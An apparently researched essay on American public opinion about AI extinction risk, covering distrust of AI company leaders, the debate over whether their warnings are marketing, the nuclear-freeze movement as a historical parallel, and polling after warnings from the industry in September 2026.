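Americans trust the leaders of AI companies less. In Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published on 30 September, 45% of adults had no trust at all in them, 29% had "not so much," and 3% had a lot. Distrust was already common in August 2023, when 82% of voters in a poll for the AI Policy Institute, listed by the advocacy group Public Citizen, did not trust technology executives to regulate themselves. In April 2025, only 5% told Quinnipiac University Poll (2025) that people and organizations representing their interests were leading AI development, although 54% said they didn't know enough to judge.

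Yet 73% of adults in the September 2026 poll were concerned that AI could threaten human survival. So at least 47% were worried about the danger but distrusted the leaders who had been warning of it.

People who don't trust leaders to fix a problem can still believe their warnings about it. Public First, a London polling company, surveyed 2,064 American adults for Politico on 13–15 September 2026. According to The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026), about half thought AI leaders who warn that the technology could kill humanity genuinely believe it, and 26% thought the warnings were marketing.

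Focus groups suggest that the leaders' names still put some people off. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) describes how conservatives and liberals turned a dial to show their reactions as they listened to a script. In July the script said people should worry about catastrophe because Elon Musk, Altman and Amodei did. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives did not. In August the script described the Hugging Face breach instead. Most participants had never heard of it, many were horrified, and warnings of catastrophe no longer sounded like scaremongering to them. But Engagious had also changed other parts of the script, and focus groups are small, so the breach alone may not explain the improvement.

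### Are the warnings marketing?

The marketing charge has four steps:

1. Saying that a product could end humanity makes it sound extraordinarily powerful.
2. Sounding powerful attracts customers and investors.
3. Company leaders give the warnings for that reason.
4. The warnings are therefore no evidence of danger.

The warnings clearly make AI sound powerful, but it is less clear whether that is good for business. In May, Axios (2026) reported that executives' own predictions about jobs were feeding Americans' apprehension. In September, Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) described the AI companies as "in full panic" because the public dislikes AI. As advertising to the general public, this has gone badly. But investors and corporate customers matter more to these companies' finances, and an investor could easily take a warning that AI might end the world as a sign that it might be worth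 trillions. The polls don't cover investors and corporate customers separately.

Altman warned about AI before he had an AI product to sell, which is a problem for the claim that company leaders warn of extinction to promote their products. In February 2015, ten months before he helped start OpenAI, he wrote on his blog that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. Such fears later helped OpenAI recruit staff and raise money, but that doesn't show he made them up. The claim also hardly applies to Bengio, a university professor, or to the many academics who signed the 2023 statement.

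Senator Ted Budd, a North Carolina Republican, wondered in Raw Story's *'I'm not buying it'* (2026) whether AI companies were "generating their own demand for future security products." This is plausible, because a company that uses AI to find security holes can also sell AI to close them. But that motive would explain warnings about hacking better than warnings about extinction.

Even if the first three steps were right, they would show only that listeners should ignore executives who would say the same thing whether or not AI is dangerous. This wouldn't mean AI is safe, because the arguments for danger and the researchers' own estimates in surveys would be unaffected.

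### Are the warnings a bid for favorable rules?

Senator Ted Cruz, who chairs the committee that would handle much AI legislation, complained to Raw Story of "rent-seeking by giant companies" that want the government to shut out their competitors. Rent-seeking means using political influence to make money without producing more. Economists call it regulatory capture when an industry succeeds in shaping its own regulation for its benefit. Senator Rick Scott said that when he was governor of Florida, companies that asked him for regulation really meant "I don't want any competition."

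Regulation can burden small companies more than large ones. A $5 million safety audit is 0.01% of the revenue of a company that takes in $50 billion a year, and 25% of the revenue of a start-up that takes in $20 million. In October 2023 two well-known computer scientists accused large AI companies of trying to use regulation against competitors. Andrew Ng, a founder of Google's AI research group Google Brain, said large companies were stirring up fear of extinction because they would rather not compete with freely available models. Yann LeCun accused Altman, Amodei and Demis Hassabis of lobbying for rules that would leave a few companies in control of AI.

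Whether a rule protects big companies depends on how legislators write it. SB 1047, a 2024 California bill, applied only to models that cost more than $100 million to train, which spared nearly every start-up. OpenAI opposed it and said regulation should come from Washington, while Anthropic said, after winning changes, that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its drawbacks. A company that gave warnings in order to be regulated would probably welcome such a bill, though OpenAI may have wanted weaker rules that it could help write. The capture theory fits better with proposals to slow every company down at once, since a freeze preserves the leader's advantage.

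Scott's simpler objection was that "you shouldn't be building something that's going to kill your family." Company leaders usually answer that somebody will build it anyway, so a careful company should get there first. This is a coherent reason to both warn and build. But someone who cared only about profit would say it too, so it shouldn't change anyone's opinion of the leaders' sincerity.

The accusation of regulatory capture is most useful for judging proposed remedies. A voter who suspects capture has good reason to read a licensing bill closely and ask who would be exempt. That suspicion is no reason to doubt a warning from someone who would gain nothing from the bill.

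### Speaking against one's own interest

If an obvious motive weakens a warning, a warning that goes against the speaker's interests should be more persuasive. In 1966 Elaine Walster, Elliot Aronson and Darcy Abrahams tested this with a newspaper interview about how tough the courts should be, attributing the same views to a habitual criminal for some participants and to a respected official for others. The criminal persuaded nobody when he wanted more lenient courts, but he was about as persuasive as the official when he wanted stricter ones.

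So arguing against his own interest made up for the criminal's bad reputation, but it didn't make him more convincing than a respectable source. Alice Eagly, Wendy Wood and Shelly Chaiken found a similar pattern in 1978 with a politician's speech about pollution. Listeners thought the speaker less biased, and moved further toward his position, when they wouldn't have expected it from his background or his audience. In a 2018 experiment by Salil Benegal and Lyle Scruggs, corrections of false claims about climate change worked best when they came from Republicans, who were speaking against their party's usual position.

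Participants in these experiments could easily tell whether a speaker was arguing for or against their own interest. This is harder to tell when the head of an AI company warns about AI. People will see the warning as sincere if they think it frightens customers away, and as marketing if they think it impresses investors. That may be why about half of Americans thought the leaders were sincere and a quarter thought they were marketing.

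Resignations are less ambiguous. Hinton left Google in May 2023 and said he wanted to talk about the dangers of AI without considering the effect on the company. He also said that Google had behaved responsibly and that it was time for him to retire at 75, so it's not clear how much he gave up. Daniel Kokotajlo gave a stronger signal when he left OpenAI in 2024. He refused to promise not to criticize the company, although he expected this to cost him shares worth about 85% of his family's wealth. OpenAI later said it would not take the shares back. Jan Leike, who led OpenAI's work on controlling advanced AI, left in spring 2024, saying that safety had come second to products, and soon joined Anthropic, a competitor. Landymore (2026), in *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI*, describes a researcher who quit Anthropic in September 2026 and accused it of "gambling with our lives."

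Denise, the Ohio bookkeeper, might start with a 20% chance that AI is seriously dangerous, so in 1,000 imaginary worlds like hers, it is dangerous in 200. Suppose company heads would give warnings in 60% of the dangerous worlds and, because alarm is useful to them, in 50% of the safe ones. She would hear warnings in 120 dangerous worlds and 400 safe ones, so a warning should raise her estimate only to 23%. Now suppose a particular researcher would give up a fortune in protest in 5% of the dangerous worlds and 1% of the safe ones. That would happen in 10 dangerous worlds and 8 safe ones, so seeing it should raise her estimate from 20% to 56%.

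But Denise didn't choose the researcher in advance. The leading companies employ thousands of people, and if one in a hundred would quit in protest even over a safe technology, dozens would quit and reporters would find them. A single resignation is therefore much weaker evidence than the calculation suggests. How many people leave, how senior they are and what they give up matter more.

All of this is inferred from experiments on other topics. Nobody has randomly assigned people to hear the same extinction warning from an executive and from someone who resigned. The polls can't isolate the effect of Hinton's departure either, because the *Statement on AI Risk* came out the same month.

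### Who should believe whom

Credentials should help a messenger most before people have taken sides. In the first two studies of *Politics matter more than credentials in laypeople’s judgments of expertise*, people who knew nothing about an expert's opinions had more trust in one with relevant training and experience. In a third, 1,776 people read about someone who had written a book on abortion. The writer was either a medical researcher with a long publication record or a person with a mechanical engineering degree and less research experience. Participants trusted the better-qualified writer more, but whether the writer shared their view on abortion had more than twice as large an effect.

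A scientist's personal stake in a subject can also divide listeners. *When research is me-search* reports how people judged a scientist studying veganism who was or was not personally affected by the subject. Being personally affected made no difference to trust on average, but it raised trust among people who liked veganism and lowered it among people who disliked it. Similarly, a researcher who quits in fear may look brave to people who already worry about AI and unbalanced to people who don't.

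These results suggest an experiment in which everyone reads the same warning, but different readers are told it came from different people. The share who then say AI could cause extinction should be higher, perhaps by 3 to 8 percentage points, when the speaker is a researcher who gave up shares to quit an AI company than when it is the head of one. The difference should be larger among the three-quarters of Americans who distrust company leaders than among everyone else. If it were not, distrust of the leaders would not explain why their warnings persuade fewer people.

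A university scientist with no ties to the industry should be about as persuasive as the researcher who quit, just as the official was about as persuasive as the criminal. If the researcher were clearly more persuasive, that would mean sacrifice itself persuades people, apart from removing suspicion.

The head of a company should persuade liberals more than conservatives, as in the focus groups. This prediction is the least certain, because it rests on a few conversations and liberals have their own reasons to distrust large companies. A Republican politician should persuade Republicans more than any scientist would if Trump's dismissal of the danger has made AI a partisan issue. Otherwise, the scientist should persuade them more. For conservatives who trust neither the politician nor the scientist, an account of the Hugging Face breach that names no famous person should work better than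 a quotation from Amodei, since they would not have to decide whether to trust him.

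## Believing in a danger without acting on it

People can trust the person warning them, believe the warning and still do nothing about it. Between 29 May and 3 June 2026, The Argument, an American online magazine, polled 3,008 registered voters. Jain, its director of political data, reported that 27% thought AI was likely to cause human extinction, while 6% listed AI as one of their two top issues. Of all voters, 25% thought extinction likely but left AI out of their top two.

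The danger has little salience for those voters, meaning that it doesn't readily come to mind or rank high among their concerns. The published figures are enough to fill in the rest of the table.

| Share of all registered voters | AI in top two issues | AI not in top two | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extinction by AI likely | 2% | 25% | 27% |
| Everyone else | 4% | 69% | 73% |
| Total | 6% | 94% | 100% |

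About 7% of the voters who thought AI was likely to cause human extinction ranked it among their top two issues, compared with about 5% of other voters. Rounding makes both shares uncertain (the 7% could be anything from 4% to 11%), but the difference is small either way. Most of the voters who ranked AI that highly did not expect extinction, so they were presumably concerned about something else, such as jobs.

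### Asking about today or about the future

Pollsters usually measure salience with a question George Gallup devised in the 1930s, which asks people to name the most important problem facing the country today. That wording steers people away from future dangers to the whole world, such as extinction. To test how much the wording matters, Yeager, Larson and colleagues randomly gave 906 Americans one of four versions of the question in September 2009 and recorded the first problem each person named (*Measuring Americans' Issue Priorities*, 2011).

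| Question asked about | Economy or unemployment | Global warming or the environment | Nuclear weapons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most important problem facing the country today | 49% | 1% | 0% |
| Most important problem facing the world today | 32% | 7% | 1% |
| Most important problem facing the world in the future | 21% | 14% | 3% |
| Most serious future problem for the world, assuming nobody acts to prevent it | 10% | 25% | 2% |

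A telephone survey two months later gave similar results. Global warming and the environment scored 2% with Gallup's wording and 21% with the last wording. A low score on the usual question is therefore weak evidence that people don't care about a distant danger.

But nuclear weapons never got above 3%, although they also threaten the world's future. AI may be more like nuclear weapons than global warming in this respect. Only about 9% of British adults named AI unprompted as a likely cause of human extinction. Gallup's wording may be better for predicting votes anyway, since candidates mostly compete over today's problems.

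### Expecting nuclear war and carrying on

Fear of nuclear war is the closest precedent for fear of AI extinction. In a 1986 article in *Public Opinion Quarterly*, Howard Schuman, Jacob Ludwig and Jon Krosnick examined the same mismatch. Americans saw a serious threat of nuclear war, but few named it when asked for the country's most important problem.

In *Adult Beliefs, Feelings, and Actions Regarding Nuclear War* (1986), the psychologist Susan Fiske reviewed more than 50 studies going back to 1945. On average, people in Pittsburgh put the chance of a nuclear war in their lifetimes at one in three, and people in Chicago put it at one in two. About 70% of Americans rated their own chances of surviving one as poor, up from about 40% in the 1950s. Together, these answers mean that the typical person saw a roughly one in three chance of dying in a nuclear war. Yet most people seldom worried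 about it. Most told pollsters that they favored a freeze on nuclear arms but did nothing more, such as writing to politicians, giving money or signing petitions.

Fiske warned her colleagues not to assume that the public was secretly terrified of nuclear war. Researchers who study the subject find it urgent, and people tend to overestimate how many others share their views. She also doubted that inaction was irrational. If one citizen's protest makes no difference to whether a war happens, a person who expects war can still sensibly carry on with ordinary life.

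Most of this evidence is about 40 years old. For *People's Responses to Nuclear Weapons*, Kause, Fischer and colleagues (2026) screened 18,505 articles and found 256 suitable studies of responses since the end of the Cold War, most of them scattered and one-off. It is therefore unclear how well Fiske's conclusions describe people who grew up later.

### *The Day After*

In November 1983 ABC broadcast *The Day After*, a drama about a nuclear attack on Kansas and Missouri. More than 80 million Americans watched it, and dozens of research teams studied its effects.

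*Fallout From The Day After* (Schofield and Pavelchak, 1989) reports surveys of households two weeks before the film's broadcast and again afterward. After the broadcast, people thought about nuclear war much more and were more likely to say they would do something to prevent it, but they had less faith that their own actions would help. Many of the changes also appeared in people who hadn't watched, which suggests that the publicity and argument around the film mattered too. American missiles began arriving in West Germany and Soviet negotiators walked out of arms talks that same week, which may also have contributed.

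The film's effect on salience faded within weeks, and opinions about policy barely moved. Fiske cites more than a dozen studies, some with national samples and some with a single classroom, that found no change in views on arms control or defense spending. She attributes this to salience pushing people further in the direction they already lean. Many viewers phoned antinuclear groups, mostly for information, but they did not call or write to Congress or the White House in large numbers. In *Before and after the day after*, Crossen, Smith and colleagues (1986) surveyed random national samples by telephone just before and after the broadcast, on the same evening. They also found no new antinuclear crusade. Instead, people rallied around President Reagan, whose nuclear buildup many had expected the film to discredit.

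The dissertation *Psychological responses to the threat of nuclear war* found that people who felt more control over political events were more likely to watch the film, so comparing viewers with non-viewers doesn't show what effect the film had. It found no effects of watching.

### How the nuclear freeze turned fear into votes

Large numbers of Americans did act against nuclear weapons, but they did so before the film. Wittner, in *The Nuclear Freeze and Its Impact*, traces the campaign to Randall Forsberg, an arms researcher. In 1980 she and several peace groups called on the United States and the Soviet Union to stop testing, producing and deploying nuclear weapons. That November, 59 of the 62 towns in western Massachusetts that voted on the idea approved it.

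In June 1982 nearly a million people marched in New York, and the nuclear freeze campaign collected more than 2.3 million signatures. That fall the freeze was on the ballot in ten states, the District of Columbia and 37 cities and counties, home to about a third of the American electorate. It won in nine of the states and all but three of the localities. Five polls in 1983 found average support of 72%, with 20% opposed.

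Fear alone can't explain this, because Americans had been afraid of nuclear war for decades. The campaign had several other things that fear lacked.

The nuclear freeze campaign had a demand that ordinary people could understand and most could accept. Peace groups had already been calling for the United States alone to stop building nuclear weapons. Forsberg persuaded them to ask both superpowers to stop, which answered the objection that America would be disarming alone. In WGBH's *Nuclear Freeze at the Local Level*, an organizer recalls that the first referendum called the proposal a "moratorium" until the campaign found that "freeze" was a better word. In July 2026, *Pacing the Frontier* called for work on "technical and governance tools," which would be harder to use as a slogan.

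The campaign could also work through existing organizations. Nearly every major religious body outside the fundamentalist churches endorsed the freeze, along with 25 national unions and groups such as the American Nurses Association. A churchgoer could hear about it from a pastor and sign a petition after the service. Fiske found that antinuclear activists differed from other Americans more in how often they thought about nuclear weapons and how much they believed citizens could do than in how they felt about the weapons. They also had friends and family who approved of their activism.

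Events in Washington also helped the freeze movement grow. The dissertation *Nuclear-freeze movement in the United States, 1979-1984* lists rising military spending, careless official talk, the breakdown of arms control and a recession. Former policymakers, clergy and business leaders broke with the government and criticized it in public. Meyer argues in *How to Save the World* that movements usually grow when experts who are losing an argument inside government turn to the public for help. He thinks such political shifts explain more of a movement's size than its tactics do.

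Finally, the campaign gave people something easy to do, since anyone already in the voting booth only had to mark a box. The political scientist Austin Ranney (1983) called the freeze measures by far the greatest success for liberals in the 1982 referendums, but he noted that they did not arouse unusually high voter interest. The freeze won millions of votes from people who may have thought about nuclear war no more often than their neighbors did.

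The same history suggests why movements fade while the danger remains. According to Meyer, people stop marching when governments seem to be dealing with the problem. The 1963 treaty that moved American and Soviet nuclear tests underground followed years of protest, but the number of tests then increased. Wittner writes that the freeze campaign lost news coverage and shrank after 1983, though he credits it with helping to bring about the arms agreements of the late 1980s.

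### Why people who expect disaster don't act

Denise, the Ohio bookkeeper, thinks AI could end humanity but has never contacted a politician about it. The most obvious explanation is that she doesn't believe it would help. A letter from a school district's bookkeeper is unlikely to change what companies in California build.

Psychologists have studied this problem through fear appeals, messages that frighten people to change their behavior, such as photographs of diseased lungs on cigarette packets. A leading theory, which *Vaccine Perceptions Outweigh Emotional Flow in Predicting HPV Vaccination Intentions* summarizes, holds that people first judge how serious a threat is and then whether they can do anything about it. If they think they can, they respond to the danger itself; otherwise they try to manage their fear by avoiding the subject or playing it down.

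Researchers still dispute how well the theory holds up. In 2015 Melanie Tannenbaum and colleagues pooled 127 papers with more than 27,000 participants and found that fear appeals had a modest overall effect on attitudes, intentions and behavior (effect size 0.29). The effect was larger when the message told people that they could take the recommended action and that it would work, but messages without that reassurance didn't backfire. Gjalt-Jorn Peters, Robert Ruiter and Gerjo Kok had reached a less favorable conclusion in 2013. They found only six experiments that varied threat and efficacy separately and measured what people actually did. In these, a stronger threat changed behavior only when people believed that they could act effectively.

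Few studies of fear appeals measure behavior, which is a real weakness. *Message Effectiveness of Fear Appeals in Vaccination Communication Campaigns* reviewed 54 articles and found only one that did. In that study, adding a fear appeal to information about tetanus did not change how many people got vaccinated. Almost all of this research also concerns things people can do for themselves, like getting a vaccine, and there is no equivalent for AI. If fear appeals have mixed results even when the remedy is a free injection, an extinction warning with no remedy would probably produce very little action.

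Feeling powerless explains why people don't act on the danger better than it explains why few call AI a top issue. Naming it to a pollster takes no effort, and people name inflation even though they can't do much about prices.

Distance in time could also explain part of the low ranking. In Elsey and Moss's April 2023 poll, more than twice as many Americans thought extinction by AI at least moderately likely within 50 years as within ten. A voter who expects AI to kill everyone in the 2060s might reasonably put health care first. But the nuclear evidence suggests that distance isn't the only reason. In Gallup's 1983 poll, roughly a quarter of Americans thought nuclear war fairly likely within ten years, and far fewer did anything about it. Pollsters could test this for AI by asking people when they expect extinction. If distance is the main reason, those who say "within ten years" should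 be several times as likely as other believers to rank AI in their top two.

Other researchers think people push the subject away because it reminds them of death. The idea goes back at least to 1953, when, according to *Appeal to fear in health care*, Irving Janis and Seymour Feshbach described listeners who forgot a frightening message, lost interest in it or played down the threat. The modern version, terror management theory, holds that reminders of death make people cling to their existing worldview. This is the weakest of the explanations. A project involving 21 laboratories failed to reproduce one of the theory's classic findings, with or without help from the original researchers. People also don't seem to avoid the subject when somebody offers it to them, since 80 million Americans chose to spend an evening watching a city burn on screen.

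Many people who call extinction likely may not mean it. At least 24% of respondents to the October 2025 Yahoo/YouGov poll called two nearly contradictory predictions about AI likely, so some of them were probably giving quick answers to questions they had never considered. The Argument's results fit this explanation, because people who firmly believe AI will kill everyone ought to let that affect how they rank AI. Pollsters could test this by interviewing the same voters again a few months later. Nearly all of the 27% would call extinction likely again if they firmly believed it, but only about 27% of them would if they had been answering at random.

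Weak conviction and powerlessness together seem to fit the evidence best. But loosely held opinions can harden quickly. Jain compares AI with abortion. Polls had shown that overturning *Roe v. Wade* would be unpopular, but how much it would hurt Republicans became clear only after the Supreme Court did it. Jain's colleague Kobe Yank-Jacobs fears that only a crisis will make voters care about AI in the same way.

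### The case for talking about jobs and children instead

Trippenbach and colleagues argue that campaigners needn't wait for a crisis, because AI is already doing things people care about. They fear extinction themselves, but they think leading with it has failed. As evidence, they note that Google searches for "AI extinction" rose only slightly when the *Statement on AI Risk* came out in 2023, and that searches for "AI regulation" stayed near zero until August 2025, when newspapers reported that a 16-year-old in California had killed himself after long conversations with a chatbot.

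They blame the failure to act partly on people avoiding thoughts of death, and partly on people not understanding exponential growth, which makes rapid progress in AI seem unrealistic. They also think extinction by AI is too remote from anyone's experience to prompt action. A parent can imagine losing a child to a chatbot's influence, but nobody has lived through a machine takeover.

On 20 and 21 October 2025, researchers tested 18 messages on 1,063 Americans, three for each of six themes. In each of 15 rounds, respondents saw four messages and chose the ones most and least likely to make them act, for instance by signing a petition. Messages about jobs did best, followed by those about children. Messages about weapons of mass destruction had modest appeal, and those about existential risk came last. Existential risk was the worst or second-worst theme for most groups of voters, though it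 came fourth among people aged 18 to 24.

Their plan is to win public support through concerns about jobs and children, then use that support to get laws passed that also reduce the larger danger. A law passed because of a teenager's suicide might require independent safety tests before a company releases a model, and those tests could also check for signs that the model might escape human control. They compare this to the way air pollution, wildlife and energy became a single cause called "the environment."

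The plan has some support from other polling. Jain found that voters oppose banning automation in most industries, but not in software engineering and manufacturing, the two most exposed to AI. People seem to want protection once they can see who is at risk. The message test is weaker evidence than it looks. It ranks messages against each other, so one theme had to come last even if all six would have moved people. It also didn't measure whether respondents signed anything. With three messages per theme, one badly written message can sharply lower a theme's average, as a message about a chatbot therapist did for mental health.

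The success of the jobs messages may also be misleading. In the researchers' focus groups, people cared a great deal about their jobs but rarely connected them with politics, and often thought it was up to them to retrain. So someone who picks a message about jobs in a survey may not call a legislator.

Average appeal may also be the wrong measure. The freeze began with a few committed people who then persuaded institutions, and a warning that most listeners ignore could still recruit such people. Trippenbach and colleagues concede that extinction warnings moved the people who now work on AI safety. They treat those people as unusual, but a movement needs unusual people as well as broad support.

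The hardest part of the plan is getting from one policy to the other. Trippenbach and colleagues admit that a campaign about chatbots and children could end with age limits and warning labels, which would do nothing about extinction. Such a victory might satisfy the public, as the 1963 nuclear test ban treaty seems to have done. Campaigners who worry mainly about extinction but talk only about jobs may also look dishonest and lose trust when somebody notices. They can talk about both, since Hoes and Gilardi found little sign that stories about catastrophe distract people from present harms.

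Fiske's review found that *The Day After*, a film about mass death, didn't change opinions about policy. Trippenbach and colleagues count the film as a success in changing opinion and policy despite its subject, and they explain that success by viewers' memories of bombed cities. Fiske's finding makes this explanation unnecessary. If anything, the film supports their broader argument, since even very vivid images of catastrophe produced little action on their own.

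### A London march and American ballots

On 28 February 2026 about 300 people marched past the London offices of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta. *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction*, a 2026 post on the blog SmarterArticles, reports that PauseAI, one of the organizers, called it the largest protest ever held specifically about AI safety. Joseph Miller, who runs PauseAI's British branch, said that each of its protests had been bigger than the last. But the nuclear freeze campaign filled Central Park 26 months after publishing its call, while the London march drew about 300 people 33 months after the *Statement on AI Risk*.

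On 3 November 2026, Americans in 10 states voted on 41 local measures to restrict the construction of data centers, the buildings full of computers that AI runs on, according to CNBC's count (Political Wire, 2026, *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure*). Capital B reports that the industry won only in Harwood, North Dakota (2026, *Revolting Against Data Centers*). Opponents complained about electricity bills, water use and air pollution.

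These votes don't show that people fear extinction or even dislike AI, since someone who uses a chatbot every day may still not want a noisy data center next door. But the contrast fits what researchers learned from the nuclear case. The data centers had specific locations, the harm would fall on the voters themselves, and a town could expect its vote to make a difference, whereas no town can stop a company elsewhere from building superintelligence.

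The comparison also exaggerates the difference between the two issues, because marching takes much more time than voting on one more ballot question. A march against a data center might have drawn 300 people too. The freeze measures of 1982 show that voters will support action on a distant, worldwide danger when it appears on the ballot, even though no state could impose a nuclear freeze by itself.

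Supporters of a ban on superintelligence could therefore put an advisory question on a few local ballots, as the nuclear freeze campaign did in 1980. If people fail to act mainly because they lack an easy way to do so, the measure should pass comfortably even in towns where hardly anyone calls AI a top issue. If it loses where polls had shown majority support, that support was probably shallow, although an expensive opposing campaign could also explain the loss.

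Researchers could test more directly whether feeling powerless stops people from acting. They would show everyone the same extinction warning and a form for emailing a senator. A randomly chosen half would also read a true account of how voters' letters changed a senator's vote. If the account raised the share who sent an email from 2% to 4%, an experiment with about 1,140 people in each half would have an 80% chance of detecting the increase. If a much larger experiment found no difference, either a single story is too little to change people's sense of what they can do, or powerlessness is not what stops them.

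## The warnings of September 2026

In the second week of September 2026, several people in the AI industry warned that AI could cause human extinction, and the US president responded.

The AI researcher Jacob Coxon resigned on 8 September. The next day, Evan Hubinger of Anthropic put the risk of human extinction from AI within a decade at more than 10%. On 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay calling for AI development to slow down. The Express Tribune reported that Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk had also called for a slowdown.

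These warnings had much that the 2023 *Statement on AI Risk* lacked. Hubinger gave a probability and a date, Amodei proposed a remedy, Coxon gave up a job, and the executives asked for limits on their own products. But none of them suggested anything an ordinary listener could do.

Donald Trump replied on Monday 14 September with a series of posts on Truth Social, his social network. *I am the Hoax Buster* (Basu, 2026) reports that he called the warnings part of a "sick conspiracy," accused Democrats of stoking the panic, and grouped fear of AI with climate change and the Russia investigation as hoaxes. The same day he told a technology conference by speakerphone that "the robots will not be taking over." David Sacks, who advises him on AI, had suggested the week before that the alarm was a "psyop" tied to the election season. Trump had favored rapid AI development all along, but calling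 the warnings a hoax was new, and it sent Republicans a clear signal about which side to take.

### What the pollsters asked

At least five national polls asked Americans about AI during the rest of the month. Public First had begun interviewing for Politico the day before Trump's posts. CBS News published *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) on 18 September. YouGov began polling for The Economist the same day, and *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) described the results. The sample included 1,401 registered voters (The Economist/YouGov, 2026). *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reported a poll by AP-NORC, a research center of the Associated Press and the University of Chicago's NORC. Quinnipiac published its results on 30 September.

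| Poll | Dates and sample | Subject of the question | Answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public First for Politico | 13–15 September, 2,064 adults | Risk that advanced AI eventually destroys humanity | 17% almost certain, 20% significant, 26% moderate |
| CBS News | Published 18 September | AI models acting on their own to harm people | Most are worried |
| The Economist/YouGov | 18–21 September, including 1,401 registered voters | How serious the risks of AI are | Very serious: 53% of Democrats, 45% of independents, 29% of Republicans |
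| AP-NORC | 24–28 September, 2,140 adults | Speed of AI development in the United States | 64% too fast, 27% about right, 8% too slow |
| Quinnipiac University Poll | Published 30 September, adults | Concern that future AI systems could threaten human survival | 38% very concerned, 35% somewhat |

Headlines reported that 63% of Americans saw at least a moderate risk that AI would destroy humanity, and that 73% were concerned about human survival. Five months earlier, YouGov had found 45% concerned that AI would end the human race. The 28-point difference between the two concern figures does not necessarily mean that concern rose by that much.

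The YouGov and Quinnipiac questions differ too much for a direct comparison of the results. YouGov asked about the possibility that AI "will cause" the end of the human race, while Quinnipiac asked whether future systems "could potentially threaten" human survival, which is easier to agree with. YouGov also offered a "not sure" option, which 18% chose, while only about 2% of Quinnipiac's respondents gave no opinion. Leaving out the undecided raises YouGov's figure to 55% and Quinnipiac's to about 74%. The remaining gap of nearly 20 points could come from the wording, the different ways the two pollsters reach people, or five months of news that included the warnings.

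Denise, the Ohio bookkeeper, thinks AI could end humanity one day but rarely thinks about it. She could have told Public First that the risk was moderate, Quinnipiac that she was somewhat concerned, and AP-NORC that AI was developing too fast. She could have given all three answers without having heard of Hubinger or Coxon or changed her mind since 2023.

The share of people giving the most alarmed answers may not have changed much either. In 2023 YouGov found 19% very concerned about AI ending the human race, and in spring 2026 it found 18%. Around 1 June, YouGov asked Americans about Eliezer Yudkowsky's claim that everyone on Earth will die if anybody builds superintelligence, without saying it was his. Of those asked, 22% agreed and 50% disagreed. Public First similarly found that 17% thought AI was almost certain to destroy humanity. Quinnipiac found a higher share, 38%, very concerned,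 but people can be very concerned that something "could potentially" happen without thinking it will.

Support for slowing AI down also varied with the choices people were given. When Public First offered two, 48% said AI was already good enough and developers should pause, while 31% wanted development to continue because of its benefits. Quinnipiac offered four, and 30% wanted companies to stop developing powerful systems until somebody could evaluate their safety, while 47% preferred to slow down. People who choose a pause over continuing may well prefer a middle option when they have one. CBS News likewise found that Americans wanted to slow AI development but not stop it.

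Mentioning China divided people further. *China Fears Drive Polarization On AI Regulations* (Goddard, 2026) quotes Politico's finding that respondents were split on whether slowing down was acceptable if it meant falling behind China. Trump voters were especially likely to want to keep the lead.

Safety rules were far more popular than a pause. In the Quinnipiac poll, 86% supported making AI companies meet independent safety standards, even if that slowed development. This support does not measure belief in the danger, since Engagious' *AI message testing August 2026* (2026) describes a first round of testing in which people supported six AI policies whether or not they worried about catastrophe. Proposals in the next round included a "kill switch" and stronger export controls on AI chips.

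### Questions that pollsters repeated

Quinnipiac has asked three times whether AI will do more harm or more good in people's day-to-day lives, which makes changes in opinion easier to measure.

| Poll | More harm | More good | No opinion |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | 44% | 38% | 18% |
| 19–23 March 2026 | 55% | 34% | 11% |
| Published 30 September 2026 | 53% | 34% | 13% |

Americans became gloomier about AI before March 2026, and much of the change came from people who previously had no opinion. The Quinnipiac University Poll in March had a margin of error of 3.3 points. If the September poll had about as large a sample, the true change since March was probably between a fall of 7 points and a rise of 3. That rules out a large shift against AI in general.

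It is weaker evidence about belief in extinction. A person could take Hubinger's estimate seriously and still expect AI to help with recipes and spreadsheets in the meantime. In the same September poll, 52% were more concerned about people using AI to harm humanity, and 33% about AI agents doing harm on their own.

Polls on the pace of AI development offer the next best comparison. In YouGov polls, 71% of Americans said AI was advancing too fast on 9–11 May, 65% on 29 May–1 June, and 63% on 25–27 July, when the sample was 1,559 adult citizens (YouGov, 2026). AP-NORC found almost the same share, 64%, in late September, though it worded the question slightly differently. Roughly two-thirds of Americans already thought AI was advancing too fast before Amodei called for a slowdown.

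Only one question about extinction has been asked more than once, and its results give a different impression. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* reports that concern among liberals rose from 42% in 2023 to 61% recently, while concern among conservatives barely changed, from 45% to 44%.

It is unclear how much of the rise among liberals came from the September warnings. The article's serial number falls between those of YouGov's reports on its polls of 28–31 August and 18–21 September, so the interviews could have taken place shortly before the warnings or just after them. Liberals make up between a quarter and a third of American adults, so a 19-point rise among them should by itself raise the national figure by 5 or 6 points. But the national figure was between 43% and 46% in 2023 and still 45% in spring 2026. Much of the rise may have come after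 the spring, other people may have become less worried, or the spring poll's margin of error of nearly 4 points may have obscured part of the rise.

YouGov's article on its 18–21 September poll also describes concerns about AI as "rising quickly," but a rise since an earlier poll may have begun well before September, as the change in answers to Quinnipiac's question did.

### The gap between the parties

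*U.S. Public Attitudes on Artificial Intelligence* (Eom, Mackey and colleagues, June 2026) called AI "a relatively nonpartisan issue" because nearly equal shares of Democrats and Republicans thought it very risky for society. Three months later, after the warnings, YouGov found a 24-point gap between the parties on whether the risks were very serious. Comparing the two surveys can make it look as if AI became a partisan issue very quickly.

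The June report from the University of Wisconsin was based on interviews done in October 2025, eleven months before the warnings. Other polls taken between then and the warnings also found wide gaps.

| Interviews | Answer | Democrats | Republicans | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7–16 October 2025, Eom and colleagues | AI is risky for society (top two of five answers) | 49% | 47% | 2 |
| Early 2026, YouGov | Concerned that "a technology" will end the human race | 46% | 37% | 9 |
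| 19–23 March 2026, Quinnipiac University Poll | Very concerned about AI | 49% | 28% | 21 |
| Same poll | Very or somewhat concerned about AI | 89% | 78% | 11 |
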